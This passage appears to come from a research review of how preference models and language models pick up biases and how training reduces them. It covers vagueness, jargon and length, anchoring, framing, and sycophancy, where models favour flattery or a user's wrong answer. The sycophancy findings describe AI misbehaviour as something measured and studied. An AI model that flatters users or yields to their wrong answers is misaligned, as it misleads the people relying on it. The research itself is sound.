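To correct the preference models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, then trained the models to keep preferring the original chosen response. For example, if people had preferred a clear answer about exercise to a less helpful one, the new pair would contain the clear answer and a jargon-filled version of the less helpful one.

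After training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of preference models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and training made them choose those responses even less often.

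This overshoot is unsurprising because, in the new pairs, the response with the added feature was always the worse one. A model could do well by penalising the feature wherever it appeared, just as Wang and colleagues' model learned to discount a majority that was always wrong. Adding pairs in which the better response has the feature might prevent this.

For sycophancy, though, it isn't necessarily bad for a preference model to disagree more with people. A developer who wants an honest assistant may want the preference model to score flattery lower than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the preference models they tested, so we don't know whether an assistant trained with them would have become less sycophantic.

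Removing sycophancy from a preference model's activations has given mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed a direction that separates agreement with a user's answer from disagreement, and measured how often the model favoured a user's wrong answer on questions it would otherwise get right. In one model, this rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on a set of reasoning questions. In another, it fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths problems.

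The people who compare responses have cognitive biases too, and a preference model can learn them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how likely each comparison is to reflect a bias, and lowering β, which sets how strongly the difference in scores predicts the person's choice, for those likely to be biased. With a score difference of 2, the predicted preference is 88% when β is 1 and 55% when β is 0.1. At the lower value, the choice is treated as nearly random, so the model learns little from it. The method reportedly works even when a large part of the data is biased, but it relies on recognising which comparisons are biased.

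### Anchoring, framing and confirmation bias

Much less work has been done on the classic biases. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce anchoring, and reports that none of the remedies it tried removed the bias. But this was a weak test of training. The training questions contained no anchors, so the models were never trained to ignore one, and the procedure resembles Chua and colleagues' control more than consistency training. The overall score also combined the fine-tuned models' results on the test questions with the original models' results on the training questions. If half the questions had been used for training, a 20-point improvement on the test questions would have raised the overall score by only 10 points.

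A training method should at least reduce bias more than a simple instruction does. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it, although five were too few for a significant result (p = 0.057). Training on one kind of anchor seems likely to carry over somewhat to another, since Owusu and colleagues found that high and low anchors share pathways.

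The main fine-tuning study of framing, *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried to increase the bias so that models could simulate people who fall for misinformation. Its framings are styles of wording, such as emotional language or an appeal to authority, rather than gains and losses. The researchers expected that penalising a model less for accepting false claims in one style would make it more credulous mainly about claims in that style.

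Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of accepting a false claim rose by 5.3 points when the claim appealed to authority. But it rose by the same amount across all styles, and by 5.6 points for claims with no special framing, so the model seems to have become more credulous in general rather than more sensitive to authority. Mistral 7B became less credulous under the same kind of training. Debiasing results could mislead in a similar way, since a model that rejected more claims of every kind would also accept fewer false claims that cite an authority.

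Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a model against confirmation bias, or to apply consistency training to anchoring or to gains and losses. Consistency training is hard to apply to framing because it needs a version of the question without the biasing cue to supply the target answer. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are both framings, and training a model to answer the second as it answers the first would make the first framing's influence permanent. A developer could instead train both versions towards the average of the two answers, or towards the answer to a version that gives both rates.

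Anchoring is easier to start with because the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues already includes pairs with and without an anchor. A developer could train on the anchoring pairs and keep the other 29 biases for testing. The results could then be compared with those of a control trained on plain questions, using several random seeds for each. Some tests should ask for a written number instead of an option and put the anchor in a new place. Others should include a number that is relevant to the answer. If the sunk cost score fell along with the anchoring score, neither turned negative, and the model still used the relevant number, a shared disposition would be a much more plausible explanation.
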